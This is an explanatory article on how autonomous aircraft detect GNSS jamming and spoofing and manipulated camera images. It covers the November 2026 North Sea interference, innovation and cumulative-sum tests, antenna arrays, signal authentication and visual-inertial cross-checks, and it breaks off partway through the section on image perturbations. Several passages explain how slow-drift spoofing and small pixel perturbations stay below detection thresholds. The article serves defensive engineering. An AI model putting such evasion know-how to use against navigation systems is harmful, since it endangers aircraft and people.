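# How autonomous aircraft detect and adapt to GPS jamming, spoofing and manipulated camera images in flight

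## What adapting to a perceived attack means

Software flies an autonomous aircraft by estimating its position, choosing a path and moving the control surfaces. To find its position, the aircraft usually relies on a global navigation satellite system (GNSS), such as the American GPS, Europe's Galileo, Russia's GLONASS or China's BeiDou. Many autonomous aircraft also carry cameras and use neural networks to extract information from the images, such as an estimate of motion or a clear spot to land. An outsider can interfere with both the satellite signals and the images. *Jamming* is radio noise that drowns out the satellite signal, so the receiver can no longer determine its position. *Spoofing* is broadcasting false satellite signals that make the receiver report a wrong position or time. An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change to an image, chosen to make a neural network give a wrong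 output. An aircraft that encounters any of these in flight has to detect the problem, identify the unreliable sensor, continue without it, and stay controllable throughout.

Airliners over the North Sea lost GPS on the evening of 9 November 2026, probably because of jamming. Hexbird, a group that analyses aircraft tracking data, counted about 80 affected aircraft between 17:08 and 17:27 UTC in *GPS interference over the southern North Sea, 9 November 2026*. It later raised the total to 140, and at the peak between 76 and 92 aircraft were without GPS at once. *GPS-сигнал зник у 140 літаків над Європою*, a Ukrainian news report by Glavcom on the later analysis, says the outages began within six seconds of each other across an area about 510 km long that included the Netherlands, eastern England and north-western Germany.

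At 18:19 local time a KLM crew reported that both of their satellite receivers had failed. Two minutes later a Lufthansa pilot reported losing one receiver, and soon afterwards the other. Infostart's *Több tucat utasszállító gépnél lépett fel váratlan navigációs zavar egyszerre* (2026) takes these times from the Dutch newspaper NRC. Seven flights approaching Amsterdam Schiphol reported problems to controllers. The interference had disrupted the satellite-guided approach procedure there, but all seven landed safely with extra instructions from air traffic control, according to Up in the Sky's *KLM-piloot meldt gps-storing tijdens nadering Schiphol* (2026). The main alternative to a satellite approach, mentioned in UA.News' *GPS interference over Netherlands affected about 80 aircraft*, is the Instrument Landing System, which guides aircraft to the runway with radio signals from the ground.

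It is still not known who caused the interference. Dutch air traffic control considers jamming likely, and the Dutch inspectorate for digital infrastructure is investigating. The tracking data give a rough location. Aircraft below 15,000 feet were largely unaffected, which suggests a transmitter near the surface, because GPS-band radio travels in nearly straight lines and can't reach an aircraft below the horizon. (The radio horizon in nautical miles is roughly 1.23 times the square root of the altitude in feet, or about 150 for an aircraft at 15,000 feet and 230 for one at 35,000.) Hexbird's best fit for the transmitter's position is 80 to 115 nautical miles north of the Dutch island of Texel. A Russian naval vessel was escorting three cargo ships through those waters at the time, and much of the press coverage focused on that vessel. But Glavcom reports that the convoy passed 14 to 18 nautical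 miles from the best-fit position, and that the model fits less well with a transmitter on one of its ships. Hexbird could neither identify the convoy as the source nor rule it out, as LBC's *Russian warship suspected of jamming GPS on 140 flights off UK coast* acknowledges later in the article.

### How often civil flights meet interference

Even for this one well-studied event, the counts range from 140 to zero. Hexbird's figures come from tracking data, as does the figure of around fifty from GPSwise, another tracking site, reported in IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026). Dutch air traffic control counted seven, based on crew reports. About 40 of the affected aircraft were in or near British-controlled airspace, but neither Nats, the British provider, nor its Belgian counterpart received any pilot reports that day.

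The tracking method works because airliners continually broadcast their position and an estimate of its accuracy. When that estimate drops sharply for dozens of neighbouring aircraft at once, an analyst can infer interference even if no pilot has reported it. Pilots need time and a reason to make a report, and a crew whose back-up navigation works may have neither. Tracking can also miss interference. GPSJAM, a public map of interference, pools a whole day of flights, and it stayed green on 9 November, presumably because nineteen minutes is little more than 1% of a day. A spoofed receiver can also broadcast a wrong position with a good accuracy estimate, so a count that relies on that estimate alone will miss it.

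Interference affected 122,600 flights over northern Europe in the first four months of 2025, according to a joint report by Sweden, Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, as cited in *Thousands of flights in Europe affected by Russian GPS jamming* (Volokita, 2025). In April it affected 27.4% of the region's flights, and more than 42% in some areas. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ cites industry data showing more than 430,000 incidents in 2024, with 700 to 1,350 flights affected per day. It also cites an airline-industry safety report that found incidents in 2025 were 193% above the 2023 level across regions including Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

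These totals are hard to reconcile. The six-state figure is about 1,000 flights a day for northern Europe alone, which is already within the industry data's range for the overall total a year earlier. Interference grew, but the two tallies very likely also count different things, since an "incident" may be one outage, one report or one flight.

Pilot reports have also increased. Dutch crews filed fewer than ten reports a year of wrong or invalid GPS signals between 2018 and 2022, according to NH Nieuws' *Valse gps-signalen misleiden passagiersvliegtuigen boven Midden-Oosten*. They filed 163 reports of spoofing in 2023 and 1,318 in 2024, a rise NH Nieuws also covered in *Extreme toename van meldingen over verstoring GPS-signaal in Nederlandse cockpits*. Some of the increase may come from pilots learning to recognise and report spoofing. The reports cover Dutch aircraft worldwide, so they are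 weak evidence about Dutch airspace.

A flight's location is a better guide to its risk of GPS interference than any global average. A risk assessment by IATA, the airlines' trade association, lists the Black Sea, the south-eastern Mediterranean and Middle East, the airspace around Kaliningrad and parts of the Arctic among the affected regions. The best available estimate is that roughly one in four flights near the Baltic encountered interference in spring 2025. Jamming remains relatively uncommon in the Netherlands, though a burst hit 58 aircraft there in July 2026. Some encounters disrupt flights. *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (Katola, 2026) describes a Finnair flight that had to climb away from its approach to Kuopio, in Finland, and land from another direction.

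All of this field evidence concerns satellite navigation. Attacks on aircraft cameras have no comparable record in service, and engineers know them mainly from research.

### From sensors to control surfaces

Flight software takes readings from sensors, which include a GNSS receiver, accelerometers and gyroscopes, usually a barometer, and sometimes cameras or a laser scanner. A *state estimator* combines these readings into a single estimate of the aircraft's position, velocity and attitude (its orientation in the air). Guidance compares that estimate with the planned route and sets a target, such as a heading or a rate of descent. Many times a second, the controller converts the difference between the target and the estimate into commands. Actuators then move the control surfaces or, on a multirotor drone, the motors change speed.

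Guidance and control rely on the position supplied by the estimator. If that position is false, they will steer the aircraft to the wrong place even when both are working correctly. *RS-2B*, by Saldiran, Cetin and Inalhan, illustrates this with a drone that sets off for a chosen landing site, comes within range of a spoofer, and follows a bent path to somewhere else.

Jamming acts on the GNSS receiver, which calculates its position and clock error by timing signals from at least four satellites. Those signals are extremely weak by the time they reach the aircraft, so a jammer can easily overpower them. The estimator then loses one of its inputs, which is harmful, but the loss is obvious.

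Spoofing enters at the same point but is harder to carry out, because the false signals must imitate the real ones and agree on a false position. Civil equipment makes this easier than it should be. In Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* (2026), Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin says that no aircraft flying today has a built-in GPS receiver that can use any signal other than the original civilian one, L1 C/A. The tools for faking that signal are freely available. A successfully spoofed receiver keeps giving positions that look normal, so the rest of the chain uses them. The effects can also continue after the aircraft has left the area where it was spoofed. NH Nieuws quotes a pilots' union official on stories of crews who were spoofed over the Middle East and were still getting false messages as they landed in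 Tokyo.

An adversarial perturbation enters through the camera. A neural network computes its output from pixel values through a long series of sums and simple functions, so anyone who has the network, or a good enough copy, can calculate whether brightening or darkening each pixel pushes the output towards the wrong answer. Changing one pixel this way has almost no effect, but hundreds of thousands of these changes together can flip the result, even when each is too slight for a person to see. An attacker without access to the image data can try for a similar effect by placing a printed pattern where the camera will pass over it. The pattern usually has to be large and conspicuous because it must work from many angles and distances.

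How the network's error affects the aircraft depends on what the network is for. If it estimates motion from the images, the error enters the state estimator, much as a false GNSS position would. If it picks landing sites, as one of Saldiran and colleagues' systems does, its output goes directly to guidance, and the aircraft may descend towards an unsafe spot even when its estimate of its own position is accurate.

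### Prediction, correction and the innovation

The state estimator is usually a Kalman filter, which repeats two steps. In the prediction step, the filter takes its last estimate and adds the motion that the accelerometers and gyroscopes have measured since then to predict where the aircraft is now. Small errors in those sensors accumulate, so the filter also increases the uncertainty it assigns to the prediction. In the correction step, the filter compares its prediction with a reading from another sensor, such as a GNSS position, and moves the estimate part of the way towards the reading. The more uncertain the prediction and the more accurate the sensor normally is, the further the estimate moves.

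The difference between the sensor reading and what the filter predicted that reading would be is the *innovation*. In the simplest case, with a single quantity to estimate:

innovation = reading − prediction

new estimate = prediction + *K* × innovation

Here the gain, *K*, is a number between 0 and 1. The filter computes it as *K* = *P* / (*P* + *R*), where *P* is the variance of the prediction (the square of its typical error) and *R* is the variance of the sensor.

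Suppose the filter predicts that a drone is 1,000 metres along its route, with a typical error of 10 metres. The GNSS receiver, which has a typical error of 5 metres, gives a position of 1,012 metres. The innovation is 12 metres. The gain is 10² / (10² + 5²), or 0.8, so the filter moves its estimate forward by 9.6 metres, to 1,009.6. An innovation of 12 metres is not suspicious, because the typical size with those two errors is about 11 metres (the square root of 10² + 5²).

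If a spoofer shifts the reported position by 200 metres at once, the innovation (the difference between the measured and predicted positions) jumps to about eighteen times its typical size, and even a crude threshold would catch it. If the spoofer shifts the position a metre at a time, the filter treats each small discrepancy as ordinary error and corrects for it, so the estimate drifts with the false signal. Jamming removes the GNSS reading, so there is no innovation from that sensor. The filter must then rely on prediction, and its uncertainty grows until another sensor supplies a correction.

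The innovation measures how far a sensor reading is from the filter's prediction, but not which of the two is wrong. If a manipulated image has corrupted the predicted position, the next accurate GNSS reading will produce a large innovation, and a filter that rejects whichever sensor disagrees with its prediction will discard the accurate reading. An ageing gyroscope or a gust that the motion model leaves out can also raise the innovation without any attack.

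### Attacks, and things that look like attacks

The UK's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems security node (TAS-S), which Lancaster and Cranfield universities ran from 2020 to 2024, included this ambiguity in its premise. Li, Wei and colleagues write in *RS2* that autonomous systems have to adapt their control decisions while running in response to attacks or "perceived" attacks, which they attribute to adversaries, uncertainties in the environment and degraded performance. A *perceived attack*, then, is any disturbance that the system treats as an attack, whether the cause is an adversary, the weather or a worn-out part.

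The node's second research strand aimed to secure autonomous systems in operation. It divided the problem into three "surfaces" that an attacker might reach. The mission surface covers decisions and path planning. The control surface, which here does not mean flaps and rudders, covers navigation and flight control. The communication surface covers the links between vehicles and networks. The strand drew on one sister strand for security foundations and on another for human behaviour. For the control surface, Lancaster University's *Research Strand 2* sets the demanding goal of a learning system that keeps track of the boundaries of its own "safe" states as they move. The Cranfield group worked on a flight controller trained by reinforcement learning, a system for finding emergency landing sites, and a navigation system that uses cameras and inertial sensors to support GNSS and detect spoofing.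 Li and colleagues also want a system to be able to detect adversarial attacks, react to them, and evolve as new and unknown types appear.

A term that covers both spoofing and gusts of wind is a poor guide to testing, because a spoofer, unlike a gust, can choose when to act and change its behaviour when the aircraft responds. If a system survives ten thousand random sensor faults in simulation, that shows very little about how it would fare against someone who searches for the one fault it handles worst.

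In the first few seconds, the aircraft has to keep estimating its position and motion before it knows the cause of the problem. Its controller needs a fresh estimate many times a second, and the aircraft can't stop in the air while its software investigates. Inertial sensors alone can supply that estimate only for a limited time, because their errors grow. A good airliner unit drifts by about a nautical mile in an hour, while the cheap sensors in a small drone can be off by hundreds of metres within a couple of minutes. Finding the cause takes far longer. Weeks after the North Sea event, investigators with recordings from dozens of aircraft still had no confirmed source. Radionavigation Laboratory's *Russian Satellites Caught Jamming GPS in Europe* (2026) recounts how researchers traced brief GPS outages across Europe to Russian satellites only in 2026, though the outages went back to 2019.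 Sometimes there is no hostile actor to find. RNT Foundation's *Airliners off U.S. coast spoofed by military testing* describes airliners that picked up false signals off the Carolinas during interference that the US government had announced beforehand.

Human crews already respond to jamming without needing to know who is behind it. Peter Westerneng, who flies Boeing 777s and 787s, says in EenVandaag's *Zorgen om verstoring gps-systemen vliegtuigen, toch kunnen piloten makkelijk zonder* that he encounters jamming on every flight to Asia. Alarms go off, and the crew switch by hand to less accurate back-ups. They use radio beacons on the ground or, if those are unavailable, a position worked out from the distance flown. In an autonomous aircraft, the software has to make the switch.

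An aircraft that acts early will sometimes act on false alarms. A *false alarm* (an alarm without an attack) can make the aircraft stop using a sound sensor, while a *missed detection* (an attack without an alarm) leaves it following a corrupted one. Pilots also face the first problem. Camiel Verhagen, who chairs the Dutch pilots' union, told NH Nieuws that spoofing makes crews so wary of their instruments that they may stop following correct indications. This is a reason for software to start with a response that is easy to undo, such as giving the suspect sensor less weight while still recording its readings. Drastic steps like an emergency landing can wait for more evidence if the aircraft is safe in the meantime.

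### What the aircraft needs in order to adapt

Suppose an uncrewed cargo aircraft had been over the North Sea that evening and the transmitter had been spoofing. The aircraft's GNSS position would have started to drift sideways, while its cameras and inertial sensors indicated that it was flying straight.

Interpretability lets the system, or an engineer on the ground, identify what is wrong. Here that means tracing the disagreement to the GNSS receiver and showing as evidence that the camera and inertial readings agree with each other and only the satellite position has moved. If the system uses a neural network, it also means finding which part of an image produced an output, because a landing-site finder that responds to a painted pattern in the corner of a field needs a different remedy from one with a dirty lens.

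Adapting means deciding what to change. The aircraft might ignore GNSS and navigate by its cameras, slow down, or take a route with more room for error. If the disturbance has affected how the aircraft handles, the controller may have to change its own settings. Each change takes the aircraft away from the configuration that engineers tested before the flight.

Continual verification therefore checks after each change whether the aircraft is still safe. A single check at the moment of switching is not enough, because the aircraft's safety can change while its configuration stays the same. Without GNSS, the position error may grow from 5 metres to 50 during a flight, which is a serious problem during a descent between buildings but hardly matters in cruise over open water.

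Without interpretability, the other two properties can make matters worse. A controller that adapts to its errors can't distinguish a spoofed position that drifts steadily sideways from the effect of a steady crosswind. It will learn to correct for the nonexistent wind, pushing the aircraft off its true course while bringing the measured error back to zero. A safety check that uses the same spoofed position will then pass, because that position shows the aircraft back on its route.

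## Detecting jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation

In GNSS positioning, an antenna picks up radio signals, a receiver locks on to each satellite's code and times its arrival, and software solves for position. Interference can leave traces at every stage, so engineers have built checks for each one, as well as checks that compare the computed position with data from the aircraft's other sensors. A check near the antenna can raise an alarm before a false position reaches the state estimator. Later checks need less radio hardware, but they run after the false signal has entered the receiver.

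### Received power and signal shape

Satellite signals travel more than 20,000 km and arrive with about 10⁻¹⁶ watts, well below the receiver's own thermal noise. The receiver can still find them because each satellite repeats a known code. The *carrier-to-noise ratio* measures how strongly a recovered signal stands out from the background. The automatic gain control also provides a useful reading because it turns the amplifier down when the total radio power in the band rises.

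*GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Threats in UAV Navigation* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of five years of research on drones, describes a way to tell jamming from spoofing using the receiver's gain and carrier-to-noise ratio. A jammer adds noise, so both fall. A powerful spoofer also lowers the gain, but the ratio stays high because the receiver is tracking a strong, clean and false signal.

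A receiver's gain and noise readings are nearly enough to detect jamming. One detector in the survey detected jamming from abrupt changes in these readings on an ordinary commercial receiver, with 99.97% accuracy and a processing time of 20 microseconds per sample.

Spoofing is harder to detect this way. A false signal only 2 decibels (about 60%) stronger than the real one can take over the receiver, and because both signals are still below the noise, the total power hardly changes. The carrier-to-noise ratio also varies when there is no attack, for example when the aircraft banks or flies past a building. Even with a spoofer 5 decibels stronger than the satellites, an improved detector that smoothed this ratio, described in the survey, reached 98% accuracy only with a false-alarm rate of 10%, compared with 30% for the older version.

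The receiver can also check for spoofing by sliding its own copy of the satellite's code against the incoming signal. The match normally rises to a symmetrical peak where the two line up. A false signal overlapping the real one distorts that peak, but so do reflections from buildings, which are the main source of false alarms for this method. On a standard set of recorded spoofing attacks from Texas, one such detector reached 87% accuracy at a 1% false-alarm rate. Another reached 95% on one scenario from the same set by comparing the peaks of different satellites, which helps because a reflection rarely distorts all of them at once. However, the peak can look undistorted again once the false signal has pulled the receiver away from the real one.

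### Direction of arrival

Real satellites are spread across the sky, whereas a single spoofer sends all its false signals from one place, often below the aircraft. An aircraft with several antennas can measure the direction each signal comes from. The signal reaches the antennas at slightly different moments, and the receiver works out the direction from the resulting difference in phase. The main GPS signal has a wavelength of 19 cm. If two antennas are 9.5 cm apart, a signal travelling along the line between them reaches the second half a cycle later, while a signal from side-on reaches both at the same time.

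This check can detect even a perfect imitation of a satellite signal, because it doesn't depend on the signal's content or strength. It also gives the direction of the transmitter, and the same array can be set to reject signals from that direction.

The weaknesses of antenna arrays are mostly practical. A conventional array can separate fewer signals than it has antennas, and each extra antenna adds weight, cost and computation, which may be too much for a small drone. A spoofer with transmitters in several places is harder to pick out. Zeng and colleagues describe cheaper designs, including one with three antennas in a line and another that compares an ordinary antenna with one pointing down at the ground. The downward antenna should receive very little from the satellites, so a strong signal there suggests a jammer on the ground. It can't give a precise direction, but a drone may not need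 one if it only has to detect when its receiver is unreliable.

### Signal authentication

Cryptography provides a more direct test for spoofing. Galileo's Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), which entered operational service in 2025, lets a receiver check that its navigation data came from the Galileo system. The satellite broadcasts its data, including its orbit and clock corrections, followed by a short tag calculated from the data and a secret key. It releases the key some seconds later, and the receiver uses it to recalculate the tag and check that it matches the one broadcast. To forge a valid tag for altered data, an attacker would need the key before its release. The receiver confirms that the key is genuine by tracing it through a chain of one-way calculations to a root key that the Galileo operator has digitally signed.

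OSNMA catches invented or altered data, but it doesn't authenticate the signal's arrival time, which the receiver uses to calculate its distance from the satellite. Someone who records real signals and rebroadcasts them can therefore cause a wrong position even though the data is authentic. The receiver also has to wait for the key, and it needs a roughly correct clock of its own to be sure that the tag arrived before the key became public.

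Airliners can't yet use OSNMA, Galileo's authentication service, because their built-in receivers use only GPS. A drone whose receiver supports several constellations, including Galileo, can use it, but this helps only if the drone's software responds when authentication fails.

Chimera, a proposed scheme for a newer civil GPS signal, also puts verifiable marks in the ranging code, but the receiver can check them only at intervals. *Spoofing-Resilient LiDAR-GPS Factor Graph Localization with Chimera Authentication* (2023) tests a way to protect a vehicle between checks. The method compares GPS with motion measured by a laser scanner and fits a whole stretch of the recent trajectory to both. The tests used KITTI, a dataset recorded from a car, with simulated spoofing starting 100 seconds into each sequence. A version without the protection followed the false signal, and in two sequences it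 ended up further from the true position than the laser scanner alone. The protected version detected every attack and kept its error below the scanner's drift. This is an improvement, but the scanner alone had drifted by 100 metres or more after 200 seconds, so staying below its drift offers little assurance for an aircraft near obstacles.

### Agreement among satellites

A receiver needs measurements from four satellites to calculate its position. With a fifth, it can check whether all the measurements fit a single position. If they don't, at least one is wrong. *Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring* (RAIM), which civil aviation has long used to guard against faulty satellites, relies on this check.

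With five satellites, a receiver can detect a fault but cannot tell which satellite is causing it. With six, it can leave out each satellite in turn and check whether the measurements from the other five agree. If only one satellite is faulty, only the set that excludes it will agree, so the receiver can drop that satellite and continue navigating. *Navigating Turbulence* (Felux, Lenders and colleagues, 2025), a study of interference in conflict zones, gives six as the minimum for detecting and excluding a fault.

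RAIM works well for the problem it was designed for, a single satellite with a bad clock or orbit. It can also catch a spoofer whose signals don't agree with each other, or one that has captured only some of the satellites. It can't catch a spoofer that supplies a full set of false signals consistent with one false position, because all the measurements agree. It also doesn't help much against jamming, which may leave the receiver with too few satellites to run the test.

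A jump in the receiver's calculated clock error can also be a sign of spoofing. False signals rarely match the timing of the real ones exactly, so the error may jump when the receiver switches between them. Checking for this takes very few resources, and Zeng and colleagues consider it a good fit for drones that depend heavily on GNSS, but a more careful spoofer can make the jump small.

### Agreement with inertial, visual and barometric sensors

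Accelerometers, gyroscopes and cameras don't use satellite signals, so a GNSS spoofer can't control their readings. They are therefore the best available way to detect a false position that has passed every radio check, although each has its own limitations.

The inertial check is the simplest. A gyroscope measures how fast the aircraft turns, and adding up its readings gives the change in heading. If GNSS shows a turn that the gyroscope did not measure, one of them is wrong. Feng and colleagues, cited in the survey, tested this comparison on quadcopters in straight and curved flight. A later version applied a learned classifier to past and current sensor readings and detected spoofing within a second of its start. Because inertial errors accumulate, the comparison is precise for sudden changes but becomes less precise over minutes.

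Cameras can measure motion over the ground. One system in the survey tracked features in the images, combined the result with inertial data, and compared it with GNSS. It detected 98.75% of spoofing cases in less than a second on average. It needs enough light and a textured surface at a suitable distance, so it can fail in fog, in darkness or over open water.

A barometer can reveal a false climb or descent in the satellite data, but not a sideways error. Weather also changes the air pressure, which shifts the barometer's altitude reading. Near sea level, a difference of 20 hectopascals from standard pressure shifts it by about 165 metres. Comparing changes in barometric and satellite altitude over a short time avoids most of this error.

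Airliners provide some evidence that combining sensors works. Felux and colleagues report that most passenger aircraft have proved effective at detecting spoofing and excluding GPS from their position estimate. Smaller aircraft are more exposed because some use GPS alone. But if a false position passes an airliner's check, it corrupts the combined estimate, and some avionics seem unable to recover without a restart. Of 397 transatlantic flights spoofed over the Black Sea in summer 2024, 10% were still reporting severely reduced navigation performance when they reached oceanic airspace.

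### The innovation test

Any of these comparisons needs a rule for when a disagreement is large enough to count. In a Kalman filter, the usual rule is a test on the innovation. For a position in three dimensions, the innovation is a list of three differences, *r*, and the filter also calculates its covariance matrix, *S*, which describes how large those differences normally are and how they vary together. The test combines them into one number:

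*q* = *r*ᵀ *S*⁻¹ *r*

Multiplying by the inverse of *S* scales each difference relative to its expected error. A 20-metre difference therefore counts heavily in a direction where the filter is normally accurate to 3 metres, but very little where it is normally accurate to 30 metres.

If the filter's model is right and its errors follow a normal distribution, *q* follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Its average is then 3, and a threshold of 16.27 gives a false-alarm rate of 0.001 per test.

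Take the drone from the earlier example, with a typical prediction error of 10 metres and a typical GNSS error of 5, and assume that both apply independently in each direction. Each diagonal entry of *S* is then 10² + 5² = 125. If GNSS disagrees with the prediction by 12, 8 and 5 metres in the three directions:

*q* = (12² + 8² + 5²) / 125 = 1.9

This is well within the normal range. The sudden 200-metre jump from the same example gives *q* = 320, which triggers the alarm. The smallest disagreement in one direction that reaches the threshold is √(16.27 × 125), or about 45 metres.

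Even a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand is too high when the filter runs the test repeatedly. Ten independent tests a second would produce about 36 false alarms an hour, or one every hundred seconds. An aircraft could not change its navigation source that often, let alone make an emergency landing each time.

Raising the threshold to about 38 would cut false alarms to one in a thousand hours, but the smallest disagreement in one direction that triggers the alarm would rise from 45 metres to 69. The false alarm figure assumes normally distributed errors. Large GNSS errors are more common than that, especially near buildings, so the real rate will be higher, and engineers need to set the threshold from recorded flights as well as from the formula. Requiring two alarms in a row also helps, though less than calculated if one reflection can spoil several readings.

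### Adding up small discrepancies

The innovation test judges each reading separately and then forgets it. If GNSS disagrees with the prediction by a modest amount in the same direction fifty times in a row, every reading may pass, even though the run as a whole is very unlikely to be chance. The *cumulative-sum test*, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for industrial quality control, keeps a running total:

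*C*ₖ = max(0, *C*ₖ₋₁ + *z*ₖ − *b*)

Here *z*ₖ is the latest innovation in one direction, divided by its typical size, and *b* is an allowance for ordinary noise. Each step adds *z*ₖ to the total *C* and subtracts *b*, so random errors mostly cancel out. The total never drops below zero, which stops a long quiet period from hiding a later attack. When *C* exceeds a threshold *h*, the alarm goes off. A second total covers errors in the opposite direction.

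With *b* = 0.5, *h* = 5 and ten readings a second, one such total gives about 39 false alarms an hour. If the innovation shifts by one typical error and stays there, the test detects the shift in about one second on average. A single-reading test in the same direction, tuned to a similar false-alarm rate, would take about five and a half seconds.

Doubling *h* to 10 doubles the delay to about two seconds and reduces false alarms to roughly one every four hours. Raising *h* further would reduce false alarms again, but each increase gives a real attack more time to move the aircraft. Reducing *b* makes the test more sensitive to small shifts, but ordinary sensor bias will then start to trigger it too.

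### Comparing measured motion with a model of the vehicle

The detectors described so far check one sensor against another. A detector can also calculate how the vehicle should respond to its commands and check whether the sensors show that response. Hongjun Choi and colleagues at Purdue University developed this idea as *control invariants* in *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles* (2018). They started with equations for a type of vehicle, such as a quadrotor, and used recorded motion to fit the coefficients for the individual machine. The model predicts the vehicle's next state from its current state and target. A small piece of code inside the control program compares the prediction with the measurement, adds up the error over a time window, and raises an alarm if the total is too large.

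The Purdue group applied the method to eleven vehicles, including quadrotors, a hexarotor and ground rovers. It detected attacks on sensors, on the signals to the motors and on the controller's settings. It needed very little extra computation and no extra hardware, a significant advantage on a small drone. But its equations were linear approximations, and because the total was reset at the end of each window, an attacker could spread an error across several windows undetected.

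*SAVIOR* (2020), by Raul Quinonez and colleagues, addresses both weaknesses. It uses nonlinear equations of motion, which remain accurate over a wider range of manoeuvres, and replaces the window with a cumulative-sum test. The researchers built SAVIOR into two popular open-source controllers, one for aircraft and one for ground vehicles. In their comparison, attacks that stayed hidden could affect the vehicle less under SAVIOR than under control invariants.

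Neither method can resolve every disagreement. Wind, a new payload or a worn propeller changes how the aircraft responds, so the threshold has to allow for these. A false position that moves in a physically plausible way may also fit the model. Nor can the model reveal a problem with the command itself. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (Amorim, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a valid command to open the parachute while a drone is climbing. Because the drone responds as commanded, the paper considers such attacks extremely difficult for physics-based detectors to spot. It proposes checking each command against safety rules before the flight controller receives it.

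Much of the more recent work is on learned detectors, which can combine signal strength, satellite measurements and flight data without an engineer writing a rule for each. In their survey, Zeng and colleagues report accuracies of 95% to over 99% for many of these detectors. However, one fast classifier had a false-alarm rate of 4.3%, and a neural network trained to recognise normal data had a rate of 1%. If each made one independent decision a second, they would raise about 155 and 36 false alarms an hour. Many of these results also come from a small number of datasets, which, according to the survey, cover newer and more complex forms of interference poorly.

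Labelled examples of spoofing are scarce, partly because position data are private. *Self-supervised federated GNSS spoofing detection with opportunistic data* (2025), from KTH Royal Institute of Technology, proposes training detectors on unlabelled data from many devices. Each device keeps its own data and shares only what its model has learned. This could give a detector much more varied examples of normal reception, which it needs to reduce false alarms.

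Attackers can also target a learned detector itself. In *Adversarial Data-Augmented Resilient Intrusion Detection System for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Asif, Rahman and colleagues showed that small, calculated changes to a detector's input could make it classify an attack as normal. They then trained a detector on such examples, together with synthetic data aimed at its weak points, and report that it resisted these attacks much better while keeping false alarms low. Their experiments may overstate the danger, because they altered the input data directly, while a real spoofer has to produce the changes through a radio signal. However, the improved detector has been shown to work only against the kinds of attack the researchers tried.

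### The TAS-S visual-inertial detector

The detector from the TAS-S project cross-checks the GPS position against one from a visual-inertial system, which estimates motion from a front camera image, a depth measurement for each pixel and inertial readings. A pair of cameras supplies the depth, and a laser scanner fills in the pixels where the cameras fail. If the two positions disagree enough to indicate jamming or spoofing, the detector switches the data-fusion stage from GPS to the visual-inertial system for position and velocity.

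Keeping a separate visual-inertial position estimate is a sensible design because the estimate doesn't depend on the GNSS signal it is used to check. In an ordinary filter, GNSS readings help form the prediction that the software later uses to test them. The separate estimate is also already running when the alarm goes off, so it can replace GNSS.

However, the evidence for it is thin. In its final report, TAS-S (2024) describes "robust spoofing detection", but its account of the detector gives no detection rate, false-alarm rate or delay. The test also used KITTI, a dataset recorded from a car. The car stayed on a road and mostly moved forwards near buildings, parked vehicles and trees, whereas an aircraft rolls, pitches, vibrates and climbs, and may be a hundred metres above the nearest surface.

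Stereo cameras find depth from the small shift between two images, so their depth error grows quickly with distance. KITTI's cameras are about 54 cm apart. With a matching error of half a pixel, the depth error is about half a metre for an object 20 metres away and about 13 metres at 100 metres. A small drone's cameras would probably be closer together, which would make the errors larger.

The KITTI test added false GPS data to a recorded drive, so the data could not change the car's path. In flight, a false position would change the aircraft's path, which would then change the camera view and the inertial readings. The test shows that the software can switch sources and continue to estimate position on a recorded drive, but not that an aircraft would remain safe during the switch.

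The same group flew a drone to test its system for finding landing sites, not the spoofing detector. *Federated meta learning for visual navigation in GPS-denied urban airspace* (Yuksek, Yu and colleagues, 2023), a related paper, also used KITTI for training and listed data from real flights as a future step. Until someone publishes flight results for the spoofing detector, it is best described as a promising design with a preliminary test.

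### How far an error can grow before the alarm

All these detectors have to tolerate some disagreement between sensors, because sensors disagree even without an attack. An error that grows slowly enough stays within that tolerance. The filter's estimate then drifts with the false signal, and the innovation may never become large. A cumulative-sum test catches some of these slow errors but not all, because it also has to allow for noise.

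Experiments show that covert spoofing can cause navigation errors large enough to matter. Zeng and colleagues describe tests on a road vehicle in which it produced a position error of 157 metres within 100 seconds. In another study, an attack shifted a drone's heading by 1.13 degrees over 670 seconds without setting off an alarm. An aircraft that flies 10 km with that heading error ends up about 200 metres off course.

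A detection rate is a poor measure of this danger because it depends on which attacks the testers chose. A detector can score 99% on abrupt jumps and miss every slow drift. A more useful safety measure is how far an attacker could displace the aircraft before the alarm, at a false-alarm rate the operator can accept. David Urbina and colleagues argued for a measure of this kind in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016), which compared detectors by the damage an undetected attack could do and the expected time between false alarms.

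An independent reference limits the displacement, but the limit depends on how accurate the reference is. In the innovation example, the reference had a typical error of 10 metres, and the test responded to a disagreement of about 45 metres. If drift raises the reference's typical error to 50 metres, the same test responds only when the disagreement reaches about 200 metres. That is far too much for a descent between buildings, so the aircraft would need a better reference or a wider route before starting one.

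## Detecting manipulated camera images

An aircraft can use camera images to detect a false satellite position, which also makes the camera a useful target for attackers. A radio receiver can measure signs of a false signal, such as excess power, but an altered image may look normal. Evidence on these attacks comes from image collections, simulations and a few test flights.

### Why many tiny changes add up

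Most research limits an image attack by how much it may change any single pixel. If *x* is the original image, with brightness values from 0 to 1, and *x*′ is the altered one, the perturbation stays within a bound ε when

|*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel *i*

With ε = 0.01, each pixel changes by at most about 2.5 steps on the usual 0–255 brightness scale, which a person is very unlikely to notice. With ε = 0.3, pixels can change by up to 76 steps, and the image usually looks noisy.

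A simple linear score shows how such small changes can matter. Suppose a program decides whether a landing site is clear by multiplying each pixel by a weight and adding up the results:

*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

If *s* is positive, the program reports that the site is clear. The image has 100 × 100 pixels, so *n* is 10,000, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. Changing one pixel by 0.01 changes *s* by only 0.0001. But if every pixel with a positive weight becomes 0.01 brighter and every pixel with a negative weight becomes 0.01 darker, the 10,000 changes together raise *s* by 1. A site that scored −0.6 now scores +0.4, and the program reports it as clear.

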